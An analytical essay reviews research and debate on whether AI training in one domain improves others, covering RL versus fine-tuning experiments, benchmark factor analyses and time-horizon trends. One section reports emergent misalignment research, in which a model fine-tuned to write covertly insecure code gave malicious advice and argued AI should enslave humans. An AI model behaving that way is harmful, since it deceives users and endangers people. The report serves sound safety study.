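Yudkowsky bases the case for a common core on human abilities. The encyclopedia-style article *General intelligence* gives a version of this argument. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers have an instinct for dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', yet people can learn an enormous range of subjects that evolution never prepared them for. A fairly small set of differences therefore seems to have produced a very general ability. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that people can design cars even though the brain has no "Car Design Cortex" in the way that it has a visual cortex.

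Yudkowsky later claimed that events had gone further his way than he had predicted. By his account, Hanson thought that developers would have to train AI on many specific domains, with little generalisation between them. Instead, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 could do a wide range of things with a simpler design than Yudkowsky had thought necessary. This is good evidence that AI doesn't need a different design for every subject. It is weaker evidence for transfer, because GPT-3's training text already covered almost every subject, so the model could have learned both chemistry and poetry without its chemistry improving its poetry.

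Yudkowsky discussed the subject again in September 2021 with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a written conversation titled *Ngo and Yudkowsky on Alignment Difficulty*. He compared related skills to driving red cars and driving blue cars. A system trained to drive red cars very well could also drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. He thought that people underestimate how many tasks are related in this way. Someone who doesn't know what proving theorems and making stone axes have in common, for example, will think the two skills are less related than they are.

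Ngo thought there was also an opposite bias, in which people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any creature able to see could also hear. Ignorance of the details could therefore mislead people in either direction, so the car comparison doesn't settle whether programming and law are more like red and blue cars or more like sight and hearing.

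Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about agency. Ngo imagined an AI that had trained on experiments lasting hours or days and was excellent at them, but forgot what it was doing after a week because its training had never rewarded a long memory. On this view, persistence doesn't come with intelligence and has to be trained like any other skill. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or word fragments) that could then handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, and going from hours to months would be a much larger one.

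Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. He thought an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. He thought science would be harder to separate from general ability, since a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to distinguish between them. AI's recent success at proving theorems doesn't show whether Ngo or Yudkowsky was right, because Ngo had expected that AI could become far better than people at proving theorems while remaining limited elsewhere, and Yudkowsky had allowed for it.

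Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed more clearly in a later conversation. Ngo argued that narrow AI would become better at scientific research than a person of low intelligence before anyone built a general intelligence. Yudkowsky said he did not mainly expect this, and that AI without much general intelligence would probably stay below that level. Today's models do research in mathematics and AI that most people could not do, yet they still have obvious gaps. This favours Ngo, unless today's models count as general intelligences, in which case Yudkowsky's prediction does not apply to them.

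The idea that general intelligence has a common core is hard to test. A commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* sees language models as another case of machines doing something that people had thought required a general core. A believer can always reply that the machines must have some of the core, or that the task never needed it. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* quotes a more useful answer, which describes what the world would look like without a core. Animals would differ more in what they can think about, and people would be worse at applying what they know to new things. These are reasonable expectations, but they concern brains, and AI developers don't train models the way evolution shaped brains.

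### Why practice might make a model narrower

Branwen told Barber he expected models to become more specialised, and their skills to carry over less, the more developers concentrate training on a few domains such as coding. Ruthenis suggests this could happen because deep learning tends to find the shallowest abilities that fit the training data, as close to a table of memorised answers as the data allow. Training on a million GPU programs would then teach a model a million GPU tricks, and it would develop a general strategy only if those tricks were not enough.

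How true this is probably depends on how varied the training is, since tricks that work well on a narrow set of similar problems work badly on a broad one. Another of Barber's respondents, Jacob Buckman, thought that transfer goes from minimal to broad as developers add computing power and data, but he had no idea how broad it would get before either ran out.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that human generality is an illusion, which would make humans, Yudkowsky's main example of a common core, an example of specialisation. They add three arguments about machines. First, no learning method is best for every problem, a result known as the "no free lunch" theorem. Second, training on several tasks can make a model worse at each, because the tasks compete for space in the network or require conflicting changes to its settings (negative transfer). Third, many large models send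 each input to a specialised part of the network, which the researchers take as a sign that breadth comes from combining specialists.

The theorem has little bearing on whether programming helps with law. It covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern that anyone could learn, whereas fields of human work have much in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Similarly, people may well be hopeless at almost every conceivable task, but they learned to design cars, and forecasters care about transfer between things people do. Negative transfer is a more serious objection because it makes a prediction that developers can measure.

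Their alternative goal of fast-learning specialists is also close to one of Greenblatt's extremes. They would measure progress by speed of learning, and an AI with deeply integrated skills would score very well. They disagree with Yudkowsky about whether to call this general, and they expect the best protein-folding system to differ from the best laundry-folding system.

The evidence from humans that skills carry over is also open to doubt. One reader of Greenblatt's note pointed out that excellent physicists tend to be clever, so those who learn economics faster than other beginners might have done so without any physics. Testing whether physics itself helps would require randomly assigning people to years of physics or years of something else. That is hardly practical, but a developer can copy a model, give extra training to only one of the copies and compare them.

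### What each view predicts

Besiroglu suggested to Barber that people who disagree about transfer should name experiments whose results would depend on who is right. The arguments above imply different results.

| View | What tests should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Attached skills | A small, weak model can learn the skill from a large one's answers. Practice in one field barely shortens the practice needed in the next. |
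| Integrated skills | Small models fail to copy the skill unless they become generally capable. A new field needs little practice. |
| Agency transfers | Training on long programming projects helps with long projects in other fields, and helps much less with short questions of fact. |
| Data efficiency | Each generation of models needs fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar subject, whether or not the subject resembles programming. |
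| Tool-writing | Better programmers do better in other fields only when they can run code, and only on tasks that a program can do. |
| A common core | Gains spread even between fields that have little content in common. |
| Specialisation narrows | The more training developers concentrate on one field, the smaller the gains elsewhere, until other abilities get worse. |

Several of these could be true at once. Agency might transfer while knowledge of GPUs does not, and a moderate amount of coding practice might help other skills while a very large amount harms them. Transfer also depends on how similar the fields are, so evidence that training in programming improves mathematics is little evidence that it would improve diplomacy.

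To distinguish these views with the tests, researchers must compare copies of a model that differ only in the training under study, and know what the original model had already been trained on.

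## Does training a model in one domain improve it in others?

Training a language model on mathematics often makes it better at science and programming too, but the effect varies with the model and the training method, and is sometimes negative. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. To measure transfer, they divided each model's average relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. Most of the models that did well at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) transferred more than models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), regardless of size or family.

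Those models also differed in their training data and much else, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained copies of it on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer. Two others learned by SFT from a larger model's correct solutions, either with or without long reasoning. The table gives each copy's average score, in per cent, on three groups of four tests.

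| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, short solutions | 32.3 | 45.2 | 29.0 |
| SFT, long solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

"Other reasoning" covers science, medicine, programming and planning, and "other tasks" include conversation, following instructions and spotting false statements. The paper lists 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0. All three copies improved at other reasoning on average, but only the RL copy improved at the other tasks. The RL copy's programming score rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while both SFT copies' scores fell.

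RL also changed the model's writing less. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the RL copy ranked only 14 words or word fragments differently from the original model. An SFT copy ranked 158 differently, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a mathematics solution. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined the same copies and found that RL and SFT had each changed about 98% of the parameters, by similar amounts, so the amount of change to the network does not by itself explain the difference.

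### Two models, the same training, opposite results

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems, then tested both on 14 tasks outside mathematics. Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tasks and Gemma on only four. On eight tasks, one model improved while the other got worse.

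| Test | Qwen, before and after RL | Gemma, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
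| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Some of the 14 differences are too small to mean much. Gemma also gained little in mathematics, perhaps because Google had already trained it to follow instructions, so it had less to transfer. But that doesn't explain why it became worse at planning.

One of Qwen's failures shows how a gain in mathematics can come with a loss elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues asked for five facts about axolotls, and the original model correctly made one request to a fact-finding tool. The mathematics-trained model could still use the tool and made the same request, but it failed the test because it didn't stop there. It simulated further conversation and repeated the request.

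The experiment also weakens part of Huan and colleagues' result. They had found that RL slightly improved Qwen at following instructions and spotting false statements, but Cheng and colleagues found that RL made the same original model worse at both, with nearly the same data. SFT still did more damage than RL in the newer experiment. After SFT, Gemma got worse on all 14 tasks outside the training domain, and Qwen got worse on ten. Both models imitated solutions from a larger Qwen model, which probably suited the smaller Qwen better.

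### Is SFT worse, or does it get worse data?

In SFT, a model usually learns from one worked solution per problem, while in RL it makes many attempts at each. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT can match or beat RL with suitable data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Huan and colleagues trained their models fairly briefly.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared RL and SFT on more equal terms. RL on mathematics raised the average score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12 other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tests. When the researchers increased the number of solutions to about 138,000, matching the number of attempts RL had produced, SFT roughly matched RL on the other tests.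 About 98,000 of these solutions had wrong final answers, but adding them helped, possibly because many of their intermediate steps were right.

SFT did best, and beat RL, when 90% of the solutions came from the RL-trained copy and 10% from a larger model. So SFT can pass on the benefits of RL, which is a good reason to doubt that imitation always leads to memorisation. The result is weaker evidence that a developer could skip RL, because most of the solutions came from a model that had already been trained with it.

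### Mathematics gains from everything, logic from little

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a single domain, then tested each copy on all four domains. The logic problems were about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, and the puzzles covered 36 other types. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

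| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves problems improved Qwen's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics hardly improved its logic or puzzle-solving. Yang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining but few logic puzzles, so any kind of training could activate its mathematics but not its logic. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that transfer varies sharply with the training domain.

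The order of training also made a large difference. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. In the opposite order, it scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science, which is no better than guessing on four-option questions. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 64% in logic, compared with 88% for a model trained only on logic. This looks like the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues described, in which tasks compete within one network. However, when Yang and colleagues mixed the three subjects together, the logic score rose to 95%, so the subjects competed only when the model was trained on them one after another.

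Training on programming can also improve a model's mathematics. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training, its scores rose on all four of their mathematics tests. On AIME 2024, its score rose from 33.1% to 46.2%.

### Between checkable and open-ended work

All these experiments reward answers that a computer can check, but most human work is harder to grade. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on either kind of work improves performance on the other. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each and varied the prompts and the reward independently. The reward came either from an automatic check or from a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer without being given the correct answer.

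| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat improved performance in mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Training on mathematics also improved conversation, but only about half as much as training on chat did. Using more checkable questions did not close this gap, since a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, scored 30.3 in conversation.

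Another language model graded the conversations, and such graders have biases. A second grader gave much lower scores but still put the chat-trained model well ahead. If larger models behave the same way, training on mathematics and code should improve open-ended work somewhat, but developers will also need to train models directly on open-ended work.

### New ability, old ability or better formatting?

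Gains outside the trained domain could come from three changes in the model. Training may draw out knowledge that the model already had, which researchers call elicitation. It may teach a general habit of reasoning, such as checking each step. Or it may only teach the model to write its answers in a form that the scoring program can read, which would raise scores in many subjects without making the model better at them.

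Better formatting clearly explains some of the gains. Before mathematics training, Yang and colleagues' model scored 8–11% on the science questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. After the training it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing, so the gain is little evidence of better scientific reasoning.

It may also explain a large part of Huan and colleagues' result. Their untrained Qwen scored 10.7% on the planning test ACPBench, and RL raised this to 65.4%. Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same untrained model and 66.1% after RL. The two teams' scores after RL are close, so most of the difference between a 55-point gain and a 12-point gain probably comes from how they tested the untrained model. ACPBench accounts for about two thirds of the average gain in "other reasoning" that Huan and colleagues found after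 RL. Scores on the other three tests in that group rose by an average of 9.5 points.

Formatting can also exaggerate losses. After SFT, both models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment scored 0% on a test that asks whether a statement contains false information. The answers are "Yes" or "No", so guessing would score about 50%. The zero suggests that the models had stopped answering in the required form, rather than that they had forgotten the facts. SFT may need very few examples to change how a model presents its reasoning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that just ten examples with corrupted content can substantially improve reasoning scores.

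Yin and colleagues used another model to sort every wrong answer on MATH500 into reasoning errors and formatting errors, where the reasoning was right. They then inspected the formatting errors by hand.

| Training | Correct | Formatting errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 1.8% | 26.6% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 0.6% | 19.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20.0% |

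Fewer reasoning errors account for about seven of the eight points gained from mathematics training, and for a similar share of the gain from chat training. This is the best evidence that the improvement is not just in formatting. However, the researchers counted endless repetition and other garbled answers as reasoning errors, so some of the improvement could come from producing fewer of those.

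The error analysis doesn't cover programming, where formatting probably matters more. Yin and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 32.9% on HumanEval before training and 87.2% after mathematics training. The smaller model in the same family had scored 58.5% before training. The larger model is unlikely to have had less programming ability, so much of its 54-point gain may have come from formatting programs correctly.

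A simpler control is a test on which the untrained model already formats its answers well. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models practised finding counterexamples to false mathematical statements. RL raised the score on MATH500 from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the untrained model already answered in the right form, RL raised the score only from 83% to 88%, and SFT did not raise it at all. The smaller gain is the more believable measure of transfer, but GSM8K is also mathematics, so it tests transfer only to a closely related task.

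### Could the model already do it?

If training mostly elicits existing ability, a model without that training should catch up when given enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RL, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On AIME 2024, RL raised Qwen's success rate with one attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%. With 1,024 attempts, however, Qwen solved 90% of the problems before RL and 83% after it. RL made correct answers much more frequent but didn't increase the number of problems Qwen could solve in 1,024 attempts.

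The same pattern did not hold on BoxNet, a task Qwen rarely solved before training, where RL raised the success rate with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Such comparisons are also unreliable when they depend on very rare successes. The whole difference on AIME 2024 comes from two problems. The untrained model solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once.

Cheng and colleagues also sorted 16 answers to each of 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, as expected under elicitation if training favours methods that already work. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's answers to the same question. For one programming problem, the untrained model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually chose a faster search. Sixteen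 answers per question are too few to tell whether a strategy is new or was just rare before training.

Two of Yin and colleagues' results also suggest that training elicits abilities the model already has. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts, which can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, produced most of the gains in mathematics and programming. And when they repeated their mathematics training on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its MATH500 score rose by only about three points and its HumanEval score by about two, which suggests that the same training helps much less when a model has less ability to elicit. But Llama had already had instruction training, so its gains may also have been small because it had less to learn about formatting.

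When a model learns from a stronger teacher, its gains in other domains may come from the teacher rather than from practice in the training domain. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies a method in which a small model writes its own answers and learns from a larger model's corrections. The small model generally improved at mathematics even when all the questions were about programming or science. It evidently learned some of the larger model's mathematical skill from the corrections, so this is not evidence that practice in programming teaches mathematics.

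### Learning to finish the job

Longer tasks provide better evidence for a general habit. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of requested features that worked, but it fell to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, including one whose projects take hours, much longer than anything in its training. On that benchmark, it solved five of 20 projects, up from one before training.

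Even when the untrained model failed, it had usually come close. On one benchmark, its typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new features. On the tasks it newly solved, the trained model was better at covering every requirement, testing its work against the instructions and not breaking what already worked. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned how to finish work rather than new facts about programming. They work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they have an interest in a good result.

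Both the training and the tests were in programming, but the same group reports an earlier result that crosses domains. Training on long office tasks that included no software engineering raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, from 20.5% to 26.3%. This small gain is the kind of transfer that Eli Lifland's argument about agency predicts, since office work and programming share few facts but both reward persistence and checking.

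### When dispositions transfer

Training can also spread behaviour that nobody intended to teach. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class, so the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

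The training transferred a disposition rather than an ability, because GPT-4o could already write malicious advice and only became more willing to do so. The effect shows that narrow training can change behaviour very broadly, but it is poor evidence that a superhuman programmer would become a superhuman lawyer. Ordinary training can also cause milder changes. After mathematics training, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model became worse at refusing harmful requests appropriately, and its score on one safety test fell from 74.0% to 66.3%.

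### Small models and short training

Apart from Kimi, the models whose sizes are given above have between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues' training runs on the four-billion-parameter model took about three hours on a single machine. Some of the smaller differences are noise. When Yin and colleagues trained one model twice with different random seeds, its scores on the science test GPQA differed by four points, which is as large as many of the cross-domain effects in these experiments.

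None of the small models became superhuman at anything. Huan and colleagues' best one solved about 56% of the problems in a contest for secondary-school students. A model at that level still uses a lot of its pretraining knowledge badly, so almost any practice can help it, while a model that already uses this knowledge well may gain less from elicitation. But Ryan Greenblatt expected models to integrate their skills more as they become more capable, which would make transfer stronger in frontier models than in these small ones.

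## Do abilities in different domains rise together in the strongest models?

Scores in different domains rise together to a remarkable extent, but it is much harder to find out why. Companies rarely publish experiments in which they train copies of a frontier model on different subjects and compare the results, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence: whether models that do well in one domain also do well in others, whether different abilities grow at similar rates, and whether a model has skills that its developer says it never trained.

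### How much do test scores have in common?

Principal component analysis (PCA) shows how well a few numbers can summarise many test scores. Suppose every model has taken the same n tests. PCA looks for the weighted sum

c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

that varies most between models. Here z₁ is a model's score on the first test, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread, and w₁ is the weight of that test. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation. This sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first. If 12 tests had nothing in common, each component would hold about a twelfth of the variance. If all 12 measured exactly the same ability, the first component would hold all of it.

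In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the benchmark results behind its ability index, the ECI. The first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, such as 0.30 for difficult science questions, 0.27 for a set of games and 0.23 for repairing software. A model that was good at one of these was usually good at the others.

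The second component was much smaller, and only just larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weights for visual puzzles, video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch thinks the pattern reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

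Many models in this dataset had not taken many of the tests, so Epoch estimated each missing score from similar models, which may have made the results look more consistent than they were. But analyses of more complete data find an even larger first component. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had all taken the same 12 tests by July 2026. The first component explained 79% of the variance, and no other component was larger than random scores would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten tests, and concluded that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

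This makes it possible to predict a model's score on one kind of work from its scores on others. Four of Zhu's tests imitate paid professional work or jobs that require several steps with software tools. A simple average of a model's scores on the other 11 tests explained a mean of 77% of the variation in scores on these four. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%. This small gain disappeared with some other prediction methods, but it suggests that a single number leaves out some real differences between models.

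Models that rank high on tests in one category also tend to rank high in others. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation is 0.68 between tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests.

Researchers disagree more about how many smaller factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, and another that found one general factor explaining about 66% of the variance. The *ADELE technical blog* partly attributes such conflicts to test sets that cover too few aspects of intelligence. If a set contains only exams and programming problems, no analysis of it can find a separate factor for persuading people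 or running a meeting.

### Rising together is not passing people together

Even if every ability rose at the same rate, AI would pass humans at different times in different domains, because humans are better at some things than others. Most people solve some abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on doctoral-level science questions, while many models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

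The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first put humans and models on a single scale, which had trouble with abstract puzzles, and later replaced it with four. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rates every model and every group of people separately on abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. The four scales predicted held-out scores far better than one did. On scientific knowledge, the best models had passed every human group. On agent tasks, they had just reached the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026, and the trend would take them past a committee of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they were still behind experts and were projected to pass the top human performers only in mid-2028.

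These dates depend on several assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available. Without extra assumptions about which humans are more able and how models improve, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of four abilities. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs ranked humans differently relative to models. The lead in science also comes mostly from tests that reward broad recall, which is only a small part of doing research.

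### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch gives two possible reasons why one component accounts for so much of the variance. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so raising that ability improves the model at all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

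AI abilities in different domains have risen together at some times but not at others. When DeepMind made AlphaGo better at Go, the system didn't improve at anything else. But early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Test scores look much the same whether or not skill in one domain improves skill in another. Suppose a company has one team for coding and another for law, and neither skill helps the other. Its 2024 model scores 20% in coding and 10% in law, its 2025 model 50% and 40%, and its 2026 model 80% and 70%. The two scores are perfectly correlated, although nothing transferred. Any collection of models from different years will show some of this correlation, because newer models are better at almost everything.

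Zhu tried to remove the effect by subtracting the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance the tests shared before this adjustment and 59.6% after it. The sample was small, so the true reduction could be zero or more than twice as large. Either way, models of the same age still tend to be good or bad at many things together. A deep world would produce this pattern, but so would a contingent world in which some companies have more computing power, data and staff than others and use them on every subject.

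In a contingent world, a company whose AI is superhuman at programming still has to pay to develop every other skill separately, and broad progress continues only while companies can afford to work on everything. Epoch sees no clear limit to how many subjects developers could cover this way, so AI could still become superhuman in most fields.

Epoch took the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's excellent coding agents were not exceptional at advanced mathematics without extra effort. That weakness did not last, since Levent Alpöge worked with a later Claude model to find his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have trained its models on more mathematics, or their mathematical ability may have improved along with their other abilities. Epoch thought that companies' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries might be stronger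 evidence, because they would have less reason to buy these tasks if general ability were enough. But companies could also buy them because practice in one industry helps in others.

### Testing models on something unusual

Epoch suggested telling the two worlds apart by finding an unusual task that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. In a deep world, models that are better overall should also be better at this task, while in a contingent world their ranking on it should be close to random. The test compares models with each other, so a task that every model does badly can still be informative.

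Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what is in the models' training data. People also pay more attention to tests on which the best models do badly, which makes unusual weaknesses look more common than they are. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to measure whether AI learns from repeated attempts, and reported that models did poorly on it. Tests like this attract attention, but poor results alone don't show whether stronger models do better than weaker ones.

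WeirdML, the coding benchmark that developers have not focused on, had a weight of 0.26 in Epoch's first component, about as much as the better-known tests, so models that were better overall also did better on it. But progress on WeirdML did not speed up when reasoning models appeared, although progress on Epoch's other measures did.

Results from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, are harder to explain by a single general ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests, says that it is not more capable overall than the company's earlier Claude Fable 5. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that it scored three times as high as the next-best model on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of novel problems. Such a large difference between two models of similar general ability must have a more specific cause. The model could be better at handling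 new situations, or it could have practiced on similar puzzles.

### Do abilities grow at the same rate?

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used nine existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons in several domains besides software. It estimated how long the tasks take people, sometimes from records and sometimes from educated guesses. The results are now out of date, but the comparison is still one of the broadest of its kind.

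| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, mathematics contests, science questions | about 50–200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving cars (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind software. METR suggested that clumsy tools might explain part of the gap, because on OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, 75% of the failures its developers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

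AI soon improved at computer use. The best OSWorld score reached 72.6% by the end of 2025, about the same as the 72.4% that people scored in the original study. This shows that AI can improve quickly in a domain where it was far behind, once developers have a reason to work on it. OSWorld tasks are simple, though, so the score doesn't show that the time horizon for computer use had caught up with the one for software.

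The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has since measured time horizons for computer security. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found in February 2026 that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's data gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for software over about the same period. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated eight months for security, so the two rates may not stay this close. Security also overlaps heavily with programming, so a match between them is much less surprising than one between, say, programming and nursing would be.

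Similar growth rates are also consistent with both deep and contingent worlds. If one ability drives everything and some domains are harder, horizons will grow in parallel at different levels. They will also grow in parallel if companies expand their training in every domain as their computing power increases. The slower growth in self-driving is weak evidence either way, because a car company built that system separately from the language models.

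METR also included few domains where AI did badly. Benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for, and researchers may prefer to build them in fields where they expect progress. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely mostly on skills that none of the benchmarks measured.

### Where did Claude Mythos Preview's security skills come from?

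A sudden skill that nobody trained would be better evidence of transfer than a correlation. The most prominent candidate is the ability of Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and at first gave it only to selected partners because of this ability.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released earlier in the year. Both models were given browser flaws that the browser's developer had already repaired. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these abilities, and they attribute them to general improvements in code,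 reasoning and autonomy.

Outside tests confirm that the model was a large advance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded at 73% of expert-level security tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version succeeded in six. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-protected company.

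Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them. Partner organisations reported many more flaws after its release, but they had also begun to spend far more on looking. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

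In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren Millidge (2026) suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on security tasks, though he says he is speculating without inside information. He argues that security suits RLVR almost perfectly, because a computer can easily check whether an attempt has succeeded, there is a vast amount of public software to practise on, and Anthropic already had the equipment for training coding agents. He also points to the uneven gains, which were huge in security, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. He thinks larger models bring broad, modest gains, and that a spike in one skill usually means the developer trained for it.

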